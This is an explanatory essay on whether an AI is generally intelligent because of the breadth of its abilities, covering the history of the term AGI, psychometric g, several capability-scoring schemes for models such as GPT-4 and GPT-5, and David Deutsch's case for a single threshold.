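# Breadth and general intelligence: whether a mind is general because of the range of its abilities

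## What breadth means and how the dispute arose

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of mental tasks, rather than skill at any one of them. Psychologists have argued about it for more than a century, mostly using people's test scores. Around 2000, some computer scientists adopted the phrase for their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI whose intelligence is general rather than specialised. People have disagreed ever since about what "general" requires. Some think a mind is general because it has many abilities, such as reasoning, planning and memory, each to a decent standard. Others think a mind is general once it crosses a single threshold. Still others put more weight on how well a system learns new abilities than on those it already has.

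A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were poor writers and unreliable on facts, but a user could ask them about nearly anything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses this comparison to distinguish depth, which is how well a system performs a task, from breadth, or generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can handle at all. People ordinarily mix up the two when they talk about "intelligence". Nobody can say whether the calculator or the early language model is more intelligent without deciding how much depth a given amount of breadth is worth.

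### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do any work in an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples ran from managing a mine to flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. A system that could replace people in such work would count even if it was not conscious and did not resemble a brain.

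The people who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, gives the date as 2001.

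Goertzel could have used "strong AI", but he avoided it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an odd name for Deep Blue, the IBM program that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was strong but lacked range. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue by researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on games. She points out that much of the work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

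Early definitions included a human standard, a range of abilities and a capacity to learn, all of which figured in the later dispute, before there was any system to argue about. Gubrud's definition requires a machine to "rival or surpass" the human brain. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, requires the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Goertzel was uneasy about the word "general" because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. He still thought one system could have more generality than another, and in a later paper he formally defined generality separately from degree of intelligence.

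### Breadth and depth as two axes

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) arranged depth and breadth in a grid in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", the name of its scheme. They call depth "performance", which is how a system compares with people at a given task. They call breadth "generality" and define it as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The narrow column covers systems with a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, and the general column covers systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

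| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
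| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, StockFish | none yet |

The percentiles from Level 2 upwards refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English competes only with that of people who are literate and fluent. A general rating is a minimum over most tasks. A "Competent AGI" has to reach the middle of the skilled range on most cognitive tasks and may do far better on some of them. (The pocket calculator, arithmetic prodigy that it is, scores zero, because Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI.)

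Later papers have sometimes misreported the ratings. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Level 1 general systems, "Emerging AGI", but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI. The mistake is understandable because the same chatbots also appear in the "Competent" narrow cell, though only for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, on which they had already reached that standard.

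That double entry shows that the grid's two axes are not independent. Let B(p) be the share of cognitive tasks on which a system performs at least as well as percentile p of skilled adults. As p rises, B(p) can only fall or stay the same. The chatbots of 2023 were broad if the standard was an unskilled human and narrow if it was a median skilled one. A system is therefore broad only relative to a standard, and two people who agree about every one of a model's scores may still disagree about whether it is general because they have different standards in mind. Morris and colleagues use the grid to locate several such disagreements. The claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the language models of 2023 were already AGI fits the "Emerging" row. OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, belongs nearer "Exceptional".

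The horizontal axis is much less developed than the other. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count towards generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but probably short of 100 per cent, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

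Nor is it obvious why depth should get five steps above zero and breadth only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone trying to forecast what a system will do in the world needs to know how general it is. Above a null level they propose five:

- G.1, a single speciality with no transfer even to close relatives of the task. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, here.
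- G.2, a family of related tasks with a common structure. A Waymo self-driving car is their example.
- G.3, several domains that draw on different cognitive capabilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 is at this level, and so is the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.
- G.4, the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5, all of them.

The objection holds for the two columns but applies less to the definition, since a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. The finer scale has its own problems. Whether a system covers the majority of domains depends on how the domains are divided, and there is no agreed list. The lower steps also require "mastery", which brings depth back into what was supposed to be a measure of breadth alone. Both problems affect the step from G.3 to G.4, which matters most for the argument about AGI.

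### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

Goertzel liked the term "AGI" partly because it recalled the "g factor" of psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes with some surprise that the AI debate has since gone on largely without psychologists, even though they already had a definition of general intelligence. Their definition concerns how scores on different tests correlate, which is not the same as breadth.

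Suppose five people take a test battery, which is a set of tests aimed at different abilities. Each test has a maximum of ten points.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Chloe | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Eva | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far two columns rise and fall together. To calculate it for vocabulary and arithmetic, we first find each person's distance from the column's average, which gives 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 for vocabulary and 1, 2, 0, −2, −1 for arithmetic. We then multiply each person's two distances and add up the products, which gives 8. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared distances, √(10 × 10) = 10, gives a correlation of 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 for vocabulary and memory,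 0.7 for vocabulary and puzzles, 0.7 for arithmetic and memory, 0.5 for arithmetic and puzzles, and 0.3 for puzzles and memory.

All six numbers are positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold when it holds across a whole battery of tests. Studies using real tests and large samples have firmly established that people who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others. This is a tendency in a group, and it allows many exceptions. Chloe, for example, is the best of the five at puzzles but second from the bottom at memory.

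The general factor, or g, condenses those shared correlations into one dimension. The simplest way to approximate it is to give each person a single new score, a weighted sum of the four tests, with whatever weights capture as much as possible of the differences between people. In this example that one score captures about 73 per cent of the variation in the battery. Had the four tests been entirely unrelated, no single score could have captured more than 25 per cent. (Psychologists generally prefer a method that first sets aside what is peculiar to each test, but the idea is the same.)

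Two properties of g matter for any comparison with machines. First, g describes differences within a group, so a general factor cannot be found in the scores of one person or one program, and researchers who look for g in AI need the scores of many models. Second, g depends on how abilities correlate across the group, which is separate from the range of abilities its members have, so evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other. If everyone in the example lost three points on the memory test, all five people would have worse memories, but the correlations and the general factor would stay the same. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a gap that everybody shares. Conversely, a group could be good at everything and show no positive manifold, if the small differences among its members were unrelated from test to test.

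Researchers also disagree about what causes the correlations. In the Scientific American article, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan objects to treating g as a measurable ingredient of the mind. He argues that such tests capture what a culture currently values and teaches. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that would have been beyond people a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't necessarily make them more intelligent. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, and some abilities work against each other.

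The standard classification of human abilities, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, arranges both the shared dimension and the separate abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span or knowledge of word meanings. Narrow abilities whose scores correlate closely are grouped into the broad abilities of the middle layer, which include fluid reasoning (working out unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top layer is the general factor, which summarises what the broad abilities have in common. The theory is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, though Horn doubted that the general factor corresponded to anything real. AI researchers have mostly been interested in the middle layer. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on CHC theory for ten cognitive domains and measures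 an AI's breadth and depth across them. The paper adopts the psychologists' list of abilities but not the correlations between them, which were found in people and would need fresh evidence in machines.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who calls general intelligence "a matter of breadth" may be making a claim about meaning, that "generally intelligent" just means competent across a wide range. They may instead be predicting that abilities will arrive gradually, one after another, with no sudden passage from narrow to general. People who insist on a dividing line are often making the practical claim that a court, a regulator or a company needs a threshold for acting. These claims need different kinds of support, and none of them entails another.

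Agüera y Arcas defines generality as range and thinks it arrived more or less at once. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, because a system that masters language can be asked to do an open-ended set of things. One can accept his definition without accepting his history. A scheme with levels does not imply gradual arrival, because levels describe where a system stands, and how quickly it moves between them has to be measured. Morris and colleagues, who have six levels, warn that progress between them may be nonlinear and that a system able to learn new skills might advance much faster.

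The practical claim is the most independent of the three. People grow up gradually, but the law still sets a voting age, which is useful because it is easy to check. A line for AGI could be justified in the same way even if abilities improved without any jumps, but it would also have to be easy to check, and so far such lines have not been. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the "Levels of AGI" have no settled procedure for revising the levels or their benchmarks, which leaves those decisions to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

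For a while, a great deal of money depended on one such line. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, its revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would last until a panel of experts verified that AGI had been achieved. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with a date. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) reads as the end of the AGI clause. By the time OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

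## The case for breadth: intelligence as a profile of abilities

Anyone who thinks that breadth makes a mind general has to say which abilities it must have. The usual answer is the human ones, because humans are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everybody accepts. Human thinking consists of many abilities that psychologists can tell apart, so on this view a generally intelligent machine must have all of them, at roughly the level of a capable person.

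*A Definition of AGI* contains the most detailed version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published it in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who combined Carroll's classification of abilities with Cattell and Horn's. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth.

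### What the human example supports

Few people dispute that humans are generally intelligent, though Alison Gopnik would. There is also good evidence that human abilities are separate, including the clusters of test scores behind CHC theory. Within one person, one ability can be damaged while another still works. Burnell and colleagues cite Cohen and Squire's 1980 study of people with amnesia, who could still learn and retain a new skill although their memory for facts was damaged.

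The conclusion still doesn't follow, because people may have abilities, such as hearing, that contribute nothing to their being generally intelligent. A deaf adult would lose at least seven points on the hundred-point scale of Hendrycks and his co-authors, for speech recognition, musical judgement and memory for sounds, but no one would say that deaf people lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently, though they add that each extra kind probably helps.

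The argument is sounder as a claim about what is sufficient for general intelligence than about what is necessary. If the list of human abilities is complete, a system that has them all also has whatever makes people general, so a full score would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A low score would not settle the question without checking which abilities were missing and whether a person could lack them and still be generally intelligent. Hearing and the storage of new memories are worth ten points each on the scale, but a system that could never retain anything new would raise far more doubt than one that could not hear.

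### A hundred points in ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues based a test for AI systems on the CHC map. It has ten domains worth ten points each, so a system's total is a percentage, and 100 per cent counts as AGI. They weight the domains equally partly to reward breadth and partly because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict scores on other tests well, but that may not hold for AI systems.

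Each domain divides into narrower abilities with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth two points, induction four, theory of mind (working out what other people know and want) two, and planning and adaptation one each.

The test of induction is Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. The examiners have two private sets and present the puzzles both as pictures and in words. In each form, a system gets no points for a score below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th. To earn the planning point, a system must score at least 90 per cent on two public benchmarks. In a typical question, it must plan a 14-day trip to three cities, with direct flights between only some of them and a friend to meet on certain days. The test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting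 Test, in which the player infers the rule for sorting the cards from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. A system earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

Some domains have special testing conditions. Tests of long-term memory storage must take place in a new session, usually after 48 hours' worth of other activity, with external tools switched off. In the speed tests, time a model spends "thinking" counts against it.

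Hendrycks and colleagues graded two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the r's in "raspberry" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
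| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick from two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that will not fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
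| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close browser tabs one at a time with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

(The first version of the paper gives GPT-5 58 per cent in its abstract. The difference is one point in working memory, where the summary has 5 but the detailed scores add up to 4.)

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Thirteen of those points came from mathematics and reasoning, and ten from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. The scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. People call a system's abilities jagged when it gets full marks in some areas and zero in others, as here. The largest gap is in storage, where the score is zero. Very long prompts can partly substitute for stored memories, but the exam prevents this by starting a new session.

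The domain scores also hide gaps within domains. GPT-5's six points for auditory processing come from full marks for transcribing speech and two out of three for its voice. It got nothing for hearing the separate sounds in words, keeping a rhythm or judging music. Its four points for retrieval are all for fluency. It got none of the four points for accuracy because it made things up too often. One of the accuracy questions asks for Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, and a correct answer has to say that he never fought there.

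The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require a score in the top tenth of the population, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents someone highly proficient in everything on the list. Elsewhere the exam is surprisingly lenient for a measure of breadth. A system gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. Two subjects out of five are enough in social science, and two out of four in history. A system could therefore know nothing about biology, geography or art history and still get full marks in science, social science and history.

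Anyone can grade a system on this scale, because the paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but in August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, a later model, to do better inside an agent harness (software that gives a model tools and memory), especially on the memory domains. He doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. How much better it did would depend on whether the grader counted the harness's notes as memory or as an external tool.

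The adaptation score, at least, is probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the ability is related to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a different test from the card-sorting one, so this result can't simply replace the zero, but it does mean that the 2025 profile is a poor guide to what systems could do by the end of 2026.

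### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own list, also of ten abilities. They thought earlier efforts, including the hundred-point scale, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. They drew on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing.

Eight of their faculties are basic:

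- perception, which is taking in and processing information from the environment
- generation, which is producing speech, text, movements and actions on a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks.

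The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites because each requires several basic faculties at once. Solving a problem, for instance, involves understanding it, retrieving relevant knowledge, dividing it into smaller goals, planning the steps and carrying them out.

Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. Research on human memory distinguishes short-term from long-term stores, but those are mechanisms of the brain, which a machine may not share. The DeepMind taxonomy therefore describes memory by how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. The hundred-point scale follows the research on human memory more closely, with separate domains for working memory, storage and retrieval.

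Speed counts for ten points on the hundred-point scale, but Burnell and colleagues don't treat it as a faculty. They recommend measuring it across all the faculties, but point out that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also don't list creativity separately, because judgements of quality are subjective and because producing something new and good may just be a feature of intelligent behaviour in general. They do list attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, which the hundred-point scale either omits or spreads across other abilities. For example, it includes theory of mind in reasoning and recognising emotions in faces in vision.

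The DeepMind paper profiles three imaginary systems and gives no scores for real ones. Good tests were scarce for half of the abilities on its list. When Burnell and colleagues announced the taxonomy, DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new evaluations of the five abilities where it thought the gaps were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Where five familiar abilities go

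Many people would list reasoning, intuition, planning, coding and memory among the abilities of an intelligent mind. The two schemes treat these abilities quite differently.

| Ability | Place in the 2025 hundred-point scale | Place in DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A domain of its own, worth 10 points | A basic faculty, but solving novel problems by finding patterns comes under problem solving |
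| Intuition | No entry; intuitive physics appears under knowledge and vision | No entry; intuitive physics appears under memory and problem solving |
| Planning | 1 point, within reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Coding | No entry | Divided among perception (understanding code), generation (writing it), memory (knowledge of coding) and problem solving (algorithms) |
| Memory | Three domains, worth 30 points | A basic faculty, but working memory is part of executive functions |

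Intuition usually means reaching a judgement quickly, without conscious steps. It describes how someone reaches an answer, so it has no obvious place in a list that ignores how answers are reached. A system with good hunches would get credit under whatever subjects the hunches were about. Intuitive physics, by contrast, is everyday knowledge of how objects fall, roll and break. DeepMind's taxonomy isn't perfectly consistent in ignoring how answers are reached, since its entry for reasoning says that automatic pattern matching would not usually count. Under that entry, two systems could give the same correct answers and only one would be reasoning, because of how it reached them.

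Coding is missing from the hundred-point scale for a different reason. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure basic cognitive abilities, so they left out specialised, economically valuable know-how. In their view, programming draws on reasoning, knowledge and working memory, which the scale already measures. Leaving out coding is defensible for people, since most people cannot program but are still generally intelligent. It also means that a model could progress from writing short functions to building whole applications without directly gaining any points.

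Some of the differences in the table are only in how abilities are classified. A system that cannot plan has the same weakness whether planning is placed under reasoning or executive functions. The classification does affect the total score, however. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and a quarter of what a system gets for transcribing speech. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally because they did not want to guess which were important, but equal weights are neutral only if the division into domains is neutral. Memory, for example, gets 30 per cent of the total because it is divided into three domains.

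Merging the three memory domains into one, scored at GPT-5's average across them, and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 65 per cent. Also dropping speed, as DeepMind would prefer, would raise it to 70 per cent.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also takes its domains from CHC theory, goes in the opposite direction. It scores a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain and calculates

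generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 50 per cent under this formula. If GPT-5's 57 per cent were used for the cognitive half and it scored zero on the other half, its total would be 28.5 per cent. The same answers can therefore produce a total anywhere from under 30 to 70 per cent, depending on the scheme, and each of these schemes can reasonably be said to derive from the study of human abilities.

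Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weights are one possible choice among many, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. A profile needs no weights, but someone still has to choose which abilities to list and what standard to set for each. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this point about the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort to allow.

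The lists are still not arbitrary. Both include reasoning, memory, perception and knowledge, and decades of research on people support treating these as distinct. But we cannot use that research to decide how finely to divide an ability when grading a machine, or how much planning should count relative to hearing.

### Objections to a human list

One objection is that human abilities may be the wrong categories for machines. The groupings in CHC theory come from people's scores and may not exist in a language model. GPT-4, for example, got full marks for writing essays and none for recognising letters and counting them, although children learn their letters long before they write essays. Language models take in text as chunks called tokens, which are often whole words, so they can use a word fluently without easy access to its spelling.

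Machines also have abilities that no person has. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the direct generation of images. They say that some parts of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and they describe their list as a starting point for revision. In one attempt to adapt it, they give text perception a separate entry, because a language model receives text directly, whereas people read with their eyes or fingers. They still set a human standard for this ability, which is that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

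The best reply to the objection is that AGI, on these definitions, just means matching people. A list of what well-educated adults can do is then the right standard for a machine, however strangely it is built. I think this reply is correct, but it justifies the list only as a description of human-level ability. It doesn't show that a mind must have the human set of abilities to be general, since a machine or an alien with a quite different set might cope with just as many situations. The reply also doesn't justify the domain totals. If hearing rhymes and transcribing speech are unrelated in machines, an average of the two has no clear meaning, and the narrower scores are more informative.

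A more technical worry is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it's named after. Psychologists check this for people by showing, for example, that a memory test predicts how well someone remembers things outside the test. The same test could measure something else in a model that has read thousands of similar questions.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports a case in which the link failed. Language models' rankings on psychological questionnaires designed for people did not match their rankings by behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These questionnaires measure attitudes, and a model can easily learn the socially acceptable answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about tests of reasoning or memory. It still shows that a test validated on people is not necessarily valid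 for models. Getting the same score every time does not establish validity either, since the score may be a stable measure of the wrong thing.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep their induction puzzles private, tell graders to rephrase questions and try similar ones, and treat the puzzles as a measure of inductive reasoning alone, although in people such puzzles are also a good guide to general ability. These precautions help against memorised answers, but they are less useful for deciding what a correct answer means. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* distinguishes between using a score as a description and using it as a prediction. If "GPT-5 got seven points out of ten for reasoning" is meant to describe how GPT-5 did on those tasks, it only has to be accurate. If it is meant to predict how GPT-5 will reason elsewhere, it has to be checked against new tasks of the kind in question.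 Burnell and colleagues admit that this checking is mostly still to be done for the faculties they list. They think there are good theoretical reasons to expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but they say that experiments have yet to establish such links.

The lists also leave out much of what people do with their bodies. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities from a table that McGrew published in 2009. The hundred-point scale covers twelve of them at least in part, but omits smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude such abilities because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

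That is partly justified, since a paralysed person is as generally intelligent as anybody else. But so are deaf and blind people, and sight and hearing account for 20 of the hundred points, before counting memory for sounds and images. Even if the exam tests how a system interprets pictures and sounds rather than how good its camera or microphone is, people also interpret what they touch, as when they find a key in a pocket or judge whether a peach is ripe. DeepMind's taxonomy includes motor control under generation but postpones touch, smell and the perception of temperature, though it notes that they would be useful for cooking or manufacturing. The reason for these boundaries is probably practical, since most of the systems that people want to grade have no bodies, and pictures and sounds are easy to send to them.

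The remaining possibility is that the list is incomplete in ways nobody has noticed. This would be the most damaging problem for the argument from sufficiency, which depends on the list containing everything that matters. Todd guesses that a system scoring 100 per cent would still fall short of AGI, because some important abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Two of his examples of what AI was bad at in early 2026 give this some support: organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it. Each task requires several abilities from both lists, but neither clearly matches a single entry. DeepMind's composite faculties partly cover them. A defender of the lists could also say that anyone who failed at these tasks must be weak in some listed ability, such as planning or social understanding. That may be true, but testing it would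 require a system with full marks, and none exists yet.

### Measuring generality without intelligence

It is hard to say what intelligence consists of, but Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that we can measure breadth without an answer. They separate three assumptions behind most tests of machine intelligence and want to keep only the first, generality, which is the aim of building systems that do well on many tasks. They would discard stability, the belief that a fixed set of tasks will go on representing what matters, and realism, the belief that success on those tasks comes from a real underlying property called intelligence.

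Their definition starts from a set of tasks and a probability distribution Q, which specifies how likely each task is to come up. If f(t) is a model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, the model's generality is the expected value of f(t) when t is drawn from Q, which is its average score weighted by each task's probability. The definition doesn't require a theory of what the tasks have in common or a map of the human mind.

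Part of their case is that tests of "intelligence" are poor predictors of anything else. They compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that people often preferred the model with the lower puzzle score. Puzzle scores also didn't predict performance on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. They also respond to the objection that intelligence must be real because people who are good at one thing are often good at others. They say such correlations could arise because the tasks overlap. If overlap is enough to explain the correlations, an evaluator gains nothing by assuming there is also a hidden trait behind them.

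Dhar and colleagues illustrate three approaches to generality with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports, and her robot learns to play them all. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and his robot fails at polo. The third tries to give her robot a general "athletic intelligence", but no single quantity can satisfy the conflicting demands of the three games. They conclude that one can pursue generality without a fixed list or a hidden trait.

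The story supports the part about the hidden trait better than the part about the list. The successful engineer did well because polo was in her set of tasks from the start. Her robot might have failed if the next game had been water polo. She needed to know which sports to prepare for, just as the definition needs Q. Consider a model that scores 0.9 at writing and 0.3 at finding its way around a building. If writing makes up 80 per cent of the tasks in Q, the model's generality is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If writing makes up 20 per cent, its generality is 0.42. Dhar and colleagues require only a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing, and they count it as an advantage that the sample can change as people find new uses for AI. This is useful to a company that can estimate Q from its records of what customers ask for. But when the question is whether a mind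 is general, choosing Q raises the same difficulties as choosing ten domains and their weights.

Dhar and colleagues give a good statistical reason for testing many tasks. If an evaluator draws n tasks independently from Q, averaging over them reduces the error by a factor of about √n compared with using one task. An estimate from a hundred tasks is therefore about ten times as precise as an estimate from one. Adding more questions to the same task only improves the estimate for that task.

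They also recognise that an average is not enough. Two models can have the same average even though one fails only at very hard tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. So they arrange tasks by difficulty h, plot the model's success rate ψ(h) at each level, and calculate how widely its successes are spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks at which it succeeds. Their measure of generality is 1/S. The idea is that a general system should succeed at everything up to some level of difficulty and then decline cleanly, with no odd gaps lower down.

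The formula as printed can give a more capable model a lower generality score. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, the integral gives S² = 2³/12 ≈ 0.67 for the weaker model and 4³/12 ≈ 5.33 for the stronger one. Their generality scores are then about 1.22 and 0.43. The stronger model is rated about a third as general, even though it can do everything the weaker one can and much more.

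## The case for a single threshold

The scores described so far measure breadth, but by themselves they don't show where general intelligence begins. A system with 65 points is broader than one with 57, but apart from the stipulation that 100 points count as AGI, the scale provides no basis for calling either one general. People who believe in a threshold think that one change matters more than any number of extra points. For David Deutsch it is the ability to create explanations, and for Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig it is language. Others prefer to set a test, such as doing human jobs, or to watch for a consequence, such as AI that can carry out AI research by itself.

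### Creating explanations

Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, made the most ambitious argument for a threshold in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). It has four steps:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes. The brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever the brain does.
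2. People are generally intelligent because they create explanations. They guess why things happen, then criticise and test their guesses.
3. This ability is not limited to particular subjects. If people could not understand some explanation, they would only be short of memory or speed, and they can get more of both from paper and computers.
4. Unlimited abilities of this kind tend to arrive all at once, after a small change to something limited.

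One of Deutsch's examples of the fourth step is the history of numerals. The largest standard Roman numeral is M, for a thousand, so writing a million would take a thousand Ms. The Indian system, in which a digit's value depends on its position, can express any whole number with ten symbols. Deutsch thinks minds are similar, in that a program can create explanations either on any subject or on none.

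If he is right, adding up abilities is pointless. In an extract from the essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch says that the attempt to build AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points of a later talk. On this view, a model could go from 27 to 57 on the hundred-point scale, as OpenAI's did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, without getting any closer to general intelligence.

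The first step is the most secure, but it only shows that a suitable program exists. Every laptop is a universal computer, but that does not make it generally intelligent. Any threshold must therefore be in the program, and Deutsch needs the other three steps to show that a threshold exists.

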